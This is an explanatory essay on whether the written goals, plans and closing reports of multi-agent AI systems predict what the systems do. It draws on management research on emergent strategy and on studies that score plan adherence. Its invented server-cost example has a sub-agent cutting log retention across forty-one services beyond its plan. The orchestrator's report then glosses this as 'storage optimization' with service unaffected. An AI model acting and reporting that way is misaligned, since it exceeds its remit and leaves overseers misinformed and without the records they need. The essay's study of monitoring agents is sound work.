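# Whether the stated goals and plans of composite AI systems predict their behavior

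## Stated goals, plans and realized behavior in systems of several models

A language-model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and connects to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that its text can change things outside the conversation. A composite AI system consists of several such agents working as one system through an orchestrator, messages or shared files. The orchestrator is the agent or program that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents, called sub-agents, and combines the results. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built its Research system this way, with a lead agent that coordinates the process and delegates to specialized sub-agents working in parallel.

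In a composite AI system, someone writes down the system's goal, an agent writes a plan for the work, and an agent writes an account of the result at the end. People who run these systems often read little else, since the full record of actions is usually far too long. It therefore matters how well the stated goal and plan predict what the system will do.

### An invented example

Suppose a company spends too much on rented servers. An engineer sets up an orchestrator and three sub-agents: one reads bills and usage records, one can change settings and shut down machines, and one watches response times and errors. In the prompt, the engineer tells the orchestrator to cut the monthly bill by a fifth without harming service, and gives it the company's usual procedure for such work, which is to measure, test on a copy, make the change and check the result. The orchestrator then writes a plan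 to shut down idle machines, move the nightly jobs to cheaper hours, and shrink the databases last.

The agents remove the idle machines. The nightly jobs fail twice after the move, so the sub-agent moves them back, and no agent tries again. The databases are left unchanged. The sub-agent with access to the settings finds that keeping error logs for a week instead of a year saves money. It makes that change for one service, then for forty more over the next few hours. The bill falls by 22%. In its closing report, the orchestrator attributes the saving to "removal of idle capacity and storage optimization" and adds that service is unaffected. That is true at the time, but anyone who later investigates an outage will lack logs more than a week old.

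### Five kinds of statement

The oldest text that bears on this system is the model's behavior specification, which the engineer had no hand in writing. It is the developer's published statement of how its model should behave, and it is used in training. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of people have contributed text to that company's specification, and a broad group from across the company approves the final updates. It is written mainly for human readers. OpenAI describes it as a target, usually zero to three months ahead of what the models do, and says models depart from it because training can lag behind the text, can accidentally teach something inconsistent with it, cannot cover every situation, and can generalize in unintended ways. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's counterpart, makes the stronger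 claim that its content directly shapes the model's behavior.

A specification works mainly through training. None of the four agents in the example has the specification's text in its context, which is everything a model receives as input when it produces its next output. The best public figures on how well this training works come from *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). Guo and Wolfe wrote 596 short test conversations and had a model grade the answers. GPT-4o complied with the specification in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. They warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such cases arise. The prompts are also simple, everyday and text-only. The published set does not yet cover agentic settings, so it is of little help in predicting what a sub-agent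 with permission to delete logs will do.

The engineer's sentence about the bill is a prompted objective, the goal written into the instructions given to an agent or system. The orchestrator has it in its context from the start of the run, but the sub-agents may never receive it. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's June 2025 account of its Research system, in which the lead agent breaks a query into subtasks and each sub-agent needs its own objective, an output format and guidance on tools and sources. The computing-bill system therefore has four prompted objectives, three of them written by a model. If the orchestrator told its sub-agent to "reduce the cost of these services" and left out the clause about harm, the log cuts were fully consistent with that sub-agent's objective. A claim of goal drift, the movement of an agent's behavior away from its prompted objective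 over a long run, must therefore specify whose objective it refers to in a composite AI system.

An instructed plan is a sequence of steps that a person or developer tells an agent to follow, like the company's measure-test-change-check procedure. Many programming agents have one in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives before any task. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied a common plan for fixing software bugs: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch.

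A declared plan is a sequence of steps that the agent or system writes before acting. The orchestrator's list (idle machines, nightly jobs, databases) is one example. It stays in the orchestrator's context as long as there is room, but a sub-agent has only the part that the orchestrator passed on. The sub-agent that cut the logs might not have known about the plan for databases.

The orchestrator writes the closing report after the actions it describes, so the report cannot have guided them. The orchestrator did not shut down any machines itself and relies on what the sub-agents sent back. A vague or mistaken message from a sub-agent ends up in the report without being marked as second-hand. An error in an interim report can also affect the rest of the run, because the orchestrator uses a sub-agent's account of step one when it decides on step two.

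### Why a plan in a prompt is only advice

An agent works in a cycle. The program sends the model its context, which at the start holds the instructions and the task. The model writes some reasoning and then an action, for example a command to list all machines with no traffic. The program executes the command and appends the output, called an observation, to the context. The cycle repeats with the longer context until the model ends the task or the budget runs out. The recorded sequence of reasoning, actions and observations in one run is the agent's trajectory.

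Nothing in this cycle checks an action against the plan. The plan is a few lines of text near the top of the context, and at each step the model produces whatever action its training makes likely given the whole context. Liu and colleagues call such a plan "only advisory and without enforcement" and suggest that its influence may fade as error messages, file contents and earlier reasoning accumulate after it. In the example, after two failed attempts to move the nightly jobs, the context contains pages of failure messages and one old line with the plan to move them.

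A written plan can also drop out of an agent's context. In Anthropic's account, as Willison quotes it, the lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory because the system truncates any context above 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). This keeps the plan available but doesn't make any agent follow it.

To make a plan binding rather than advisory, a developer has to build it into the program instead of leaving it in the model's context. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, built both versions. In one, the model declares a plan and the program pastes it into the context of an ordinary loop, where the model can still choose any action at any step. In the other, the model declares which type of plan the task needs, and a program written for that type takes over the control flow. For a hierarchical plan, an orchestrator splits the task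 into subgoals, the program sends each one to a worker, and the orchestrator combines the results. Oota and colleagues did not score the enforced runs on whether they followed the declared order, because the dispatch records establish this by construction.

This kind of enforcement does not guarantee that agents finish a plan. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, the enforced hierarchical plans averaged 10 to 13 steps, and agents finished every step before the budget ran out in only 30% to 41% of tasks, depending on the model. Within each step, a loop of reasoning and acting still determines what the worker does. In the case of the computing bill, a developer could block every database command until a test has passed, but that block would not have covered the log settings, because nobody had thought of the logs.

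### Intended and realized strategy

Management researchers have had terms for this kind of mismatch for decades. An intended strategy is the course of action an organization sets out beforehand, here the three items of the orchestrator's plan. A realized strategy is the course it actually took, here removing idle machines and shortening logs across forty-one services. A deliberate strategy is a realized strategy that the organization had intended, as with the idle machines. An unrealized strategy is an intended one that was not carried out, as with the nightly jobs and the databases. An emergent strategy is a pattern of actions that no one intended, as with the logs.

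Most real strategies are partly deliberate and partly emergent. Mintzberg and Waters (1985), in *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, place eight types of strategy on a continuum from deliberate to emergent, starting with "planned" and ending with "imposed". If the orchestrator had read about the first few log cuts and replied "good, continue", the remaining cuts would be partly deliberate, even though no plan lists them.

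The most important definition for AI systems is that of realized strategy, which Mintzberg defines in *Tracking Strategies* as "a pattern in a stream of actions". He traced such patterns in organizations, usually over three or four decades. The equivalent for a composite AI system is a realized pattern, meaning a regularity in what the system did, identified from its actions and not from its statements. The forty-one shortened logs form such a pattern, though any one of them alone would be only an event. The closing report doesn't help identify the pattern, since "storage optimization" could refer to almost anything. An observer has to examine the trajectories, and should decide in advance what will count as a pattern, because a long enough list of actions will contain some regularity by chance.

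### What it takes for a statement to predict behavior

A statement predicts behavior only if knowing it improves the forecast over what could be guessed without it. Counting the matches between a plan and the system's actions is not enough to show this. Suppose the orchestrator's plan had contained a single item, "shut down idle machines". The system did shut them down, so the plan would have matched its behavior. But almost anyone asked to guess how a competent administrator would cut a server bill would have said the same, so knowing the plan would not have improved the forecast.

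Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a measurement for single models. A model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will answer about a slightly different patient. It guesses once knowing only the original question and answer, and once with the explanation as well. If $A_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ its accuracy with it, the normalized gain is

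$$G = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0},$$

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. A value of 1 means that the explanation made prediction perfect, 0 means that it was useless, and a negative value means that readers would have done better without it.

In the computing bill example, with invented numbers, a forecaster who knows only the engineer's objective names the system's next change correctly 60% of the time, and one who has also read the plan does so 70% of the time. The gain is 0.10 out of a possible 0.40, so $G = 0.25$. Reporting only that the forecaster is right 70% of the time with the plan would omit the 60% baseline. Guo and Wolfe's compliance scores lack the same baseline when read as evidence of prediction, because we can't tell from an 89% score how many of those answers a person could have foreseen without reading the specification.

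Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations had a real but modest effect on how well predictors anticipated their behavior. The gains were between 11% and 36.5% of the possible improvement, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Depending on the model, roughly 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped. These results concern short answers by individual models, where the explanation is closely related to the behavior it should predict. Predicting behavior from a plan for several agents over several hours is harder, and these figures can't simply be applied to it.

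A model's stated policy can help predict its behavior even if the policy is a bad one. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that accurately reports refusing every request containing the word "bomb". The policy is silly, but the statement is useful to anyone who has to anticipate the model. The worrying case is a model that states a good policy and doesn't follow it. Pres and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, how it handles requests that encourage discrimination, and it answered that it would refuse them. When instructed to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers, it complied. The model stated the rule in one context and acted in another where it couldn't see the rule, much as a sub-agent acts without seeing the orchestrator's plan.

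"Following the plan" can refer to plan adherence or plan influence. Plan adherence is the degree to which the actions in a trajectory match the plan, and researchers have devised several scores for it. Plan influence is the difference the plan makes to behavior, compared with runs that had no plan or a different one. Liu and colleagues show that the two can differ widely. When they deleted the bug-fixing plan from the prompt, two of their four models, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, still went through much of the same sequence, so much of their adherence would have occurred without the plan. DeepSeek-R1 adhered to the plan least of the four, but it solved far fewer problems without it.

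Liu and colleagues attribute the leftover habits to training. The extreme case is end-to-end training, which trains a whole agent or team on the final outcome of tasks without prescribing the steps in between. A system trained this way may develop ways of working that no one wrote down, in which case anyone forecasting its behavior needs to know its training at least as well as its plan.

### Why this bears on claims about single-minded AI

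A system's choices are coherent if they are consistent enough to be described as maximizing the expected value of one utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Some AI safety researchers have long argued that capable AI systems will tend toward coherence, and will therefore act as if they were maximizing a single goal, pushing aside whatever stands in the way.

A composite AI system usually has a single goal, stated in its prompt, so it seems at first to fit the picture of a single-minded maximizer. If that goal predicts the behavior of the whole system well beyond the baseline, it is reasonable to infer conduct from it, for example that four agents told to make servers cheaper will pursue savings wherever they can find them. If it doesn't, the single goal is only a fact about the prompt, and evidence for or against a single-minded maximizer has to come from the system's choices,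 which could be more or less orderly than its statements. In the server example, the system's most uniform behavior was shortening logs, which was in neither the objective nor the plan. That uniformity alone would not show that the four agents were maximizing anything together.

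## What studies of organizations found about intended and realized strategy

The distinction between intended and realized strategy comes from a research project that Mintzberg and his colleagues at McGill University began in 1971. Most writers on management then treated strategy as a plan that managers formulate and the organization implements. A researcher who accepts that definition can study only what managers say they intend. In *Patterns in Strategy Formation*, Mintzberg (1978) instead defined a strategy as "a pattern in a stream of decisions", which let the group compare what an organization did with its recorded intentions.

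The group later changed "decisions" to "actions". Mintzberg and McHugh explain in *Strategy Formation in an Adhocracy* (1985) that a decision is itself a statement of intention, and that they had ended up studying actions anyway. An organization can decide to do something and never do it, so a researcher who counts decisions as behavior is partly comparing one set of intentions with another.

Mintzberg and Waters drew on eleven intensive studies for their 1985 paper. Mintzberg's collection of the group's work covers six businesses, two government bodies, an architectural firm, a university and one of its professors. The cases include Volkswagen and United States policy in Vietnam from 1950 to 1973. The study of Canada's National Film Board shows the method particularly well, because nearly everything the organization did produced a film with a date and a running time.

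### The National Film Board, 1939 to 1975

The Canadian government founded the Film Board in 1939 to make films that would interpret Canada to Canadians and to people abroad. By 1975 it had about 950 permanent staff. It averaged about 75 films a year, each made as a temporary project with its own team. Government departments commissioned some of them. Filmmakers usually proposed the rest, and a committee that included their elected representatives chose among the proposals. The committee's choices needed approval from the Film Commissioner, who ran the Board and almost always gave it. Mintzberg and McHugh call this kind of organization an adhocracy, in which experts work in project teams and coordinate mostly by adjusting to one another, with little use of rules or orders.

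The researchers worked from historical records because earlier studies had taught them that a strategy can stay the same for so long that an observer who spent two years on site might see no change. They collected traces of decisions and actions from archived film catalogs, annual reports and internal documents, and used interviews to fill gaps. They identified 2,839 original films and sorted each by features such as length, content, language and whether a government department had paid for it. They plotted the data on common time scales and looked for consistencies, which they called strategies. Where several strategies changed at about the same time, they marked the start of a new period.

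The researchers tried to explain the changes only after that, using reports from each period and interviews with people who had been there, some for thirty or forty years. They asked very specific questions based on the data they already had, to help people remember and to limit distortion. Finally, they interpreted the whole history in theoretical terms, including how deliberate each strategy had been. The full account was 383 pages long.

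With this procedure, the Board's move into television can be seen from the running times of its films alone, without asking managers. Between 1953 and 1957 the number of films lasting 12 to 15 minutes rose sharply, followed by the number lasting 26 to 30 minutes. These lengths fitted the slots of the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation's new television network.

The running times don't show whether anyone had planned the move. "Crafting Strategy", Mintzberg's 1987 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, describes how it came about. While the Board was still debating whether to make films for television, one filmmaker made a series. His colleagues followed, and within months the Board was committed to television, though its management hadn't chosen it. The Board's feature films began in a similar way. One project ran much longer than expected, the Board put the film into cinemas, and other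 filmmakers took up the idea. Films of more than an hour first appear in significant numbers in the mid-1960s.

Someone who forecast the Board's output in 1953 from management's stated intentions would have missed the largest change of the next few years. They might have predicted it by talking to the filmmakers, since each presumably meant to make a television film. Whether the strategy was intended therefore depends on whose intentions count as the Board's.

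### Three conditions for a perfectly deliberate strategy

Mintzberg and Waters set out what it would take for an organization's actions to form exactly as it had intended:

1. The organization had precise intentions, spelled out in enough detail beforehand that nobody could doubt what it wanted.
2. Virtually everyone who acted shared those intentions, or at least accepted them from the leaders.
3. The actors realized the intentions exactly, with no interference from markets, technology, politics or anything else outside the organization.

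They concluded that few if any real strategies meet all three. Perfectly emergent strategies should also be rare, because they require consistent action without any intention. Mintzberg and McHugh suspect that neither pure type exists.

The television strategy fails the first condition because the Board was still debating the question when the pattern began. It also does not fully meet the third, because the network's time slots influenced the films' length.

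The second condition causes the most trouble for anyone who wants to use a written plan as evidence. Other people in the organization may disagree with the plan or never have read it, and its authors may not mean it. Mintzberg and McHugh point out that even very detailed plans may be fantasies, or ploys to mislead competitors. So when actions depart from a plan, a researcher can't assume that the organization tried to follow it and failed. The plan is misleading as a forecast in either case, but the reason matters for improving forecasts, because a sincere plan that runs into obstacles needs a different remedy from one that nobody meant to carry out.

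Some of the types that Mintzberg and Waters place between the two extremes allow partial prediction. In an umbrella strategy, leaders set boundaries and let others choose within them. From the stated strategy, an observer can predict roughly where the organization will go but very little about which steps it will take. A consensus strategy, like the move into television, has no central statement to predict from, because many people converge on the same pattern by adjusting to one another.

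Planning seems to fit some organizations better than others. Mintzberg and McHugh expected to find deliberate strategies in what they call machine bureaucracies, which need tight coordination to mass-produce goods or services. Their group's findings partly supported this. But they add that such organizations mostly elaborate, extrapolate or copy strategies they already have. Such a plan will match behavior closely but add little to a forecast based on last year's record.

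### What people say they do

In *Theory in Practice* (1974), Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how professionals learn, described a mismatch between statement and behavior in individuals as well. A person's espoused theory is their explanation of how they would act in a given situation. Their theory-in-use is the set of rules that would account for what they do, and an observer has to infer it from behavior, as with a realized strategy.

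Their evidence came largely from seminars with working professionals. They asked participants to write up a difficult conversation from their work in two columns, one for what each person said and the other for what the participant thought but didn't say. Participants who said they believed in openness and shared decisions often wrote dialogues in which they hid their doubts, steered the other person toward a conclusion they had already reached, and tried to stay in control.

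Argyris later built an exercise around a supervisor who tells an employee that his work is not good enough. Participants read the supervisor's words and criticized him as blunt and judgmental. When Argyris asked them to write what they would say to the supervisor, many wrote something just as blunt and judgmental. He concluded that people are often unaware of the gap between how they describe their behavior and how they behave. If he was right, they were not lying when they described themselves.

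This evidence has obvious weaknesses. The participants had signed up for training, so they weren't a random sample. The dialogues were recalled or invented rather than recorded, and the researchers who read them already had a theory about what they would find. But people writing about their own conduct usually have some reason to make it look good, and the mismatch still appeared.

Argyris and Schön thought that theories-in-use were very similar across people, even those whose espoused theories differed widely. If they were right, an observer could predict fairly well how a manager would handle an awkward meeting from how that manager, or even most managers, handled earlier ones. Knowing the manager's stated principles would add little to the prediction.

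### The limits of reconstructed histories

The Film Board study gives good evidence that an organization can behave consistently for years without a central plan to do so, and it shows in some detail how that happens. One well-documented case is enough to show that this is possible. Some management textbooks make a much stronger claim, that organizations realize only 10% to 30% of their intended strategy, and credit the figure to Mintzberg.

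Histories of this kind could not yield such a number. Calculating it would require a complete list of what each organization intended, a way of deciding what counts as one intention ("expand into television" could be one or twenty), and a rule for when an organization has realized it. Mintzberg and McHugh started from actions and inferred strategies from them, so an intention that led to nothing could easily be missing from their data. Even with a proper count for every case, the average would cover only a handful of organizations, which were not chosen at random. The Film Board in particular strongly resembled an adhocracy, the form in which Mintzberg and McHugh expected emergent strategies to be most common.

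Surviving records can make a deliberate strategy look emergent if managers agreed on it without writing it down, or make an emergent strategy look deliberate if they wrote a rationale afterward. Interviews only partly solve this problem, because the people interviewed already know how events turned out. The Film Board's catalog of finished films is among the most solid evidence of this kind, but the Board's financial records for the early years are incomplete.

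Kipping and Cailluet (2010), in *Mintzberg's Emergent and Deliberate Strategies*, applied Mintzberg's framework to the European business of Alcan, a Canadian aluminum producer, from 1928 to 2007. They found that the company gradually moved from emergent toward more deliberate strategies as its structure became more centralized, although outside forces continued to influence its decisions. This may well be right, but they relied heavily on the company's archives, annual reports and staff magazine, and a centralized company probably produces more documents in which headquarters explains what it is doing. Some of the apparent shift could therefore be a change in how much the company wrote down about its intentions.

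The researcher also has to decide what counts as a pattern. The rush into television is hard to dispute, but the Film Board study also lists as a strategy a slow long-term increase in English-language films, of about two more a year. That might reflect a policy, but it might equally result from a growing budget. With 37 years of data and many features of each film to plot, there is a considerable risk of finding patterns that arose by chance. The method's four steps don't include having a second team sort the same material independently, or testing whether patterns inferred from the first twenty years hold in the next ten. Without such checks, it is hard to say how many of the strategies another group of researchers would have found.

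### Plans that matter without being followed

A more basic objection to judging plans by whether organizations follow them is that people use plans for more than prediction. A plan lets different parts of an organization prepare for the same future, and it can commit people to a course they might otherwise abandon.

Suppose the Film Board had planned to make ten films about farming in one year, but its filmmakers made six about farming and four about fishing. The plan may still have led the technical department to reserve equipment for ten films and the distribution staff to arrange screenings in rural halls, and it may be why the Board made ten films rather than seven. In the terms used for AI agents, plan adherence would be low but plan influence would be high.

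Mintzberg accepts part of this. *Rethinking Strategic Planning Part II* (1994) argues that strategic planning should have been called strategic programming, because formal procedures cannot create a strategy but can work out the consequences of an existing one. On this view, a plan for television in 1955 could have affected budgets, hiring and schedules, even though the filmmakers had started the move themselves. An observer trying to forecast those details would have had good reason to read the plan.

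He is much more doubtful that plans commit people. In the first part of the same work, *Rethinking Strategic Planning*, he says that commitment to planning does not produce commitment to the resulting strategies, and that planning does not even encourage managers to be committed to planning. Many managers would probably disagree, at least about plans announced to investors or written into a budget.

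The case histories can't settle this disagreement because they include no comparison case without a plan. The Film Board attempted some formal planning throughout its history. To measure the influence of its plans, researchers would need a similar organization without plans, or a way to restart the Film Board from the same point with a different plan.

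## How agreement between a plan and actions is measured

Researchers can rerun an AI agent from the same starting point as often as their budget allows, and each run leaves a complete trajectory. The hard part is deciding what counts as following the plan. For example, if a plan includes the line "reproduce the bug" and the trajectory contains forty commands, someone has to decide which of them, if any, carried out that line.

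### Scoring the sequence of phases

Liu and colleagues' bug-fixing plan has four phases: navigation, reproduction, patch and validation. A program labels each action in a trajectory with a phase. Opening or searching files counts as navigation, and editing the application's code counts as patching. A newly written test counts as reproduction if the agent has not yet edited the code, and as validation afterward. Running tests already in the repository falls outside the plan.

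Let $P$ be the set of phases in the plan, $m$ their number, and $S$ the set of phases that occur in the trajectory. Phase compliance is the share of planned phases that occur at least once:

$$C = \frac{|P \cap S|}{|P|}$$

For order compliance, the program notes the step at which each planned phase first occurs and lists these step numbers in the order of the plan. $L$ is the length of the longest increasing subsequence of that list, which is the largest number of phases that began in the planned order:

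$$O = \frac{L}{m}$$

Phase fidelity drops below 1 when the trajectory contains phases that the plan does not:

$$F = \frac{|P|}{|P \cup S|}$$

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three, so a high value on one can't fully make up for a low value on another:

$$PC = (C \cdot O \cdot F)^{1/3}$$

Liu and colleagues illustrate the scores with two flawed trajectories, neither of which fixed the bug. In one, the agent began writing tests at step 1, first looked through the code at step 5, edited it at step 8 and validated the edit at step 10. All four planned phases occur, so $C = 1$, and nothing falls outside the plan, so $F = 1$. The plan puts looking through the code before writing tests, so the first occurrences in plan order are steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence (1, 8, 10) contains three of the four steps, so $O = 3/4$ and the overall score is about 0.91.

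In the other trajectory, the agent read code for three steps, patched it at step 4 and submitted the result. Two of the four phases occur, so $C = 0.5$. They occur in the right order, but the formula still divides by four, so $O = 0.5$ as well. With $F = 1$, the overall score is about 0.63.

A skipped phase therefore counts twice, once under phase compliance and once under order compliance. Bad ordering lowers the score much less, partly because the program labels a new test as reproduction if it comes before the first edit and as validation if it comes after. Under the standard plan, these phases therefore can't occur on the wrong side of the patch, and only navigation can come late. A run that contains all four phases and nothing else scores at least 0.91, whatever order the agent followed. A run that follows the plan perfectly but also runs the repository's existing tests, which Liu and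 colleagues consider useful, has a fidelity of 4/5 and an overall score of only 0.93.

To check the labels, two of the researchers classified 320 actions by hand without seeing the program's answers. The three sets of labels agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' κ of 0.99, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But the sample consisted of first occurrences of the four planned phases, so it provides little evidence of how well the program recognizes actions outside the plan, which phase fidelity depends on.

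The scores are also coarse. If the agents in the server example followed the company's measure-test-change-check procedure for one idle machine and then shortened the logs of forty-one services without any test, the score would still be 1, because every phase would be present in the right order. With several sub-agents, the first test and the first change might even come from different agents doing unrelated tasks.

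### Checking every declared step

Declared plans differ from task to task, so there is no fixed list of phases to look for. Oota and colleagues therefore wrote a rule-based verifier. It first removes any text in the plan that doesn't describe an action. It then uses rules written for each benchmark to compare the remaining steps with the agent's actions by action type and object. A run passes only if the verifier matches every scorable step to an action in the declared order.

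In one household task, the agent planned to go to the countertop, take a mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. It went to one countertop, then to another where it found the mug, and carried out the rest as planned. All six planned steps have matching actions in the right order, and the extra trip doesn't count against the agent. The verifier doesn't check whether an action worked, so a command to put the mug in the machine can match that step even if the simulator rejects it.

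A run passes only if it completes every planned step, so completing nine steps of ten counts the same as completing none. This lowers pass rates for long plans. If an agent had a 90% chance of carrying out each step, independently of the others, it would pass 66% of the time with four steps but only 35% of the time with ten. Oota and colleagues find lower pass rates for longer plans, but some decline would appear even if agents were equally likely to drop a given step from a long plan or a short one. They also measure the share of planned steps completed, which avoids this problem by giving partial credit.

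They also asked two people to judge 100 of the household runs. The two gave the same answer on 71% of them. Cohen's κ corrects this for chance in the same way that the normalized gain corrects a forecaster's accuracy for the baseline:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, about 55% in this case. The resulting κ was only 0.35. It was 0.31 between the verifier and one of the two people, and 0.34 between the verifier and the other.

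Oota and colleagues take this to mean that the verifier disagrees with people about as much as people disagree with each other. That is fair, but it is weak support for the verifier, because two careful readers can't agree on the standard it is measured against. The 0.99 for phase labels is higher mostly because it is much easier to tell whether an action edits code than whether twenty actions amount to carrying out a plan.

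### A language model as judge

A language model can read plans and trajectories in any format, so it doesn't need separate matching rules for each benchmark. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of language model judges, where GPA stands for goal, plan and action. Each judge scores one aspect of a trajectory from 0 to 3, and one scores plan adherence. The instructions for the plan adherence judge include a general definition and, for the specific system being evaluated, a description of how its agents work together, one or two labeled examples, and an answer template. The judge model was Claude Sonnet 4.

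The main test used Hugging Face's Open Deep Research, a composite AI system in which a manager agent plans the work and passes parts of it to a search agent. The search agent writes its own plan for each part and revises it after up to four steps. One person scored each trajectory by hand and another verified the scores. The scores were grouped into three bands, and the adherence judge's score fell into the same band as the human score on 86.4% of the 59 trajectories held back for testing. Cohen's κ was 0.77 and the correlation was 0.917.

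These are good figures, though the 86.4% somewhat overstates the agreement. Jia and colleagues merged scores 1 and 2 after noticing that the judge and the human often differed over the middle of the scale. The percentage therefore can't show whether the judge distinguishes a run that mostly followed its plan from one that mostly didn't. The correlation, which they calculated on the full scale, suggests that it often does.

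The judge was less precise at picking out individual errors. Experts had already marked 281 errors in the test trajectories, and Jia and colleagues classed 65 of these as failures of plan adherence. The judge caught 58 of the 65, a recall of 0.89. But its precision was only 0.52, which corresponds to 53 false alarms, so counting its flags would give 111 departures from the plan instead of 65. Three quarters of its flags were correct for errors that the experts had rated as high-impact, compared with about a quarter for medium-impact ones.

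Jia and colleagues attribute the low precision partly to the small number of such errors and partly to incomplete expert labels, since the judges sometimes found real errors that the experts had missed. The judge may also have mistaken other kinds of error, such as badly formed tool calls, for departures from the plan. The published accuracy of 0.787 matches the counts above if the judge had to classify only the 281 marked errors, in which case the false alarms were real errors of another kind.

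When Jia and colleagues ran the adherence judge five times on the same trajectories, its scores were fairly stable, with a Krippendorff's α (a measure of agreement among several raters) of 0.83. The scores could still be wrong, since a judge can repeat the same mistake. The evidence also comes from only one system, because the agents' records in the two other sets of trajectories contained no explicit plans for the judge to use. The judge gives each trajectory a single score, which doesn't show whether the manager or the search agent strayed from the plan.

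### Extra steps, repeated steps and changes of plan

Oota and colleagues also used a model judge, with a 0–3 scale like that of Jia and colleagues but more explicit rules. The judge counts a step as completed only if actions or observations show it, not if the agent's reasoning merely mentions it. The measures differ most in how they handle an agent that does more than it planned, repeats itself or announces a new plan.

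| Measure | Extra steps | Repeated steps | Announced new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase scores (Liu and colleagues) | Lower the score if they belong to a phase outside the plan | No effect, since only first occurrences count | Ignored; the instructed plan remains the standard |
| Step verifier (Oota and colleagues) | Allowed | Allowed | Ignored; the plan declared at the start remains the standard |
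| Adherence judge (Jia and colleagues) | Left to the judge, under a definition that asks for strict correspondence | Mainly a matter for a separate efficiency judge | The new plan becomes the standard |
| Adherence judge (Oota and colleagues) | Allowed unless they replace or block a planned step | Allowed on the same condition | The new plan becomes the standard if the agent states it explicitly |

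These rules can give very different results for the same run. Suppose an agent plans to read the code, reproduce the bug, patch the code and validate the patch. It reads the code, writes that it can't reproduce the bug and will skip that step, then patches the code and validates the patch with a new test. Phase and order compliance are both 3/4 and fidelity is 1, so the phase score is about 0.83. The step verifier fails the run, while a judge that accepts the revised plan should give it full marks.

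The first two answers are more useful to someone who reads the plan at the start and wants to know what will happen, because the revised plan comes too late. For an engineer who reads the latest plan every hour, the judge's answer is more useful. But such a judge could give a perfect score to a system that rewrites its plan after every step, even if its first plan predicted its actions poorly. In one of Oota and colleagues' setups, a program runs one step at a time and lets the model revise the rest of the plan after each result. Agents in that setup completed 100% of their planned steps on the household tasks, probably partly because they could revise the plan.

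### Separating adherence from influence

High adherence is compatible with a plan that changes nothing. Suppose researchers give an agent 100 bugs to fix, with no plan in its prompt, and it writes a test before editing the code in 60 runs. They then add a plan that tells it to test first and run the same bugs again. This time it tests first in 66 runs. Adherence to the instruction is 66%, but the plan accounts for only 6 points:

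$$\text{influence} = 0.66 - 0.60 = 0.06$$

Even that 6-point difference might be due to chance. If the runs are independent, its standard error is about 7 points, and the researchers would need roughly 1,000 runs with each prompt to detect an effect this small reliably. The difference is also a net figure, so the plan might have led the agent to test first on ten bugs and stopped it from doing so on four others.

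To measure a plan's influence on actions, researchers need runs without the plan on the same tasks, with the same model, tools and budget. They also need runs with an altered plan, because any plan might make an agent more careful. If the agent still tests first when the plan tells it to patch first, its habits are probably stronger than the instruction. Repeated runs with an unchanged prompt are also needed to show how much behavior varies by itself. Liu and colleagues ran all three kinds. They ran the standard plan three times and compared it with no plan, two plans that each lacked a phase, two with added phases and one with the phases in a different order. In another version, they repeated the standard plan to the agent every five steps.

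Declared plans are harder to test this way, because a run without a plan leaves nothing to compare the actions with. Researchers could let the agent write its plan and then, in half the runs, delete it from the context before the agent acts. If the agent does the planned steps just as often after the deletion, the plan had little influence once written. The plan could still predict the actions well, since the same model produced both. In a composite AI system, researchers would also have to decide whether to delete the plan from the orchestrator's context, the sub-agents' contexts, or both.

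Final task success, which agent benchmarks usually report, measures neither adherence nor influence. As Oota and colleagues point out, an agent can reach the goal by following its plan, by a roundabout route, by recalling a solution from training or by chance. An agent may also fail because it followed a bad plan or because it abandoned a good one. Comparing success with and without the plan doesn't solve the problem. If the agent fixes 40 bugs out of 100 either way, the plan may have had no effect on how it worked, or may have changed its whole procedure without helping it fix more bugs. Success could also rise from 40 to 50 while the order of steps stays the same, for example because a line in the plan helped the agent find the right file.

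## Experiments on whether agents follow plans

Liu and colleagues tested whether SWE-agent, a program that runs a language model in a loop to fix software bugs, follows plans given in its instructions. They gave four models 497 real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, with eight versions of the instructions. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Devstral-small, a coding model from the French company Mistral. Including repeated runs and a second benchmark, the study produced 21,120 trajectories.

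All four models received the same standard plan (navigate, reproduce, patch, validate) and ran in the same software, but they behaved quite differently. Devstral-small consistently followed the four phases in order, and also ran the project's existing tests, which the plan didn't mention. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproduction. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan, with a phase fidelity of 0.99, but often skipped phases or did them in the wrong order. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest compliance. Predicting a run therefore required knowing the model as well as the plan.

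### What the agents did without a plan

In one version, Liu and colleagues replaced the plan with a request to meet the requirements in the bug report. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still followed much of the standard sequence, although GPT-5 mini again often skipped reproducing the bug. The two DeepSeek models mostly went straight from reading code to patching it.

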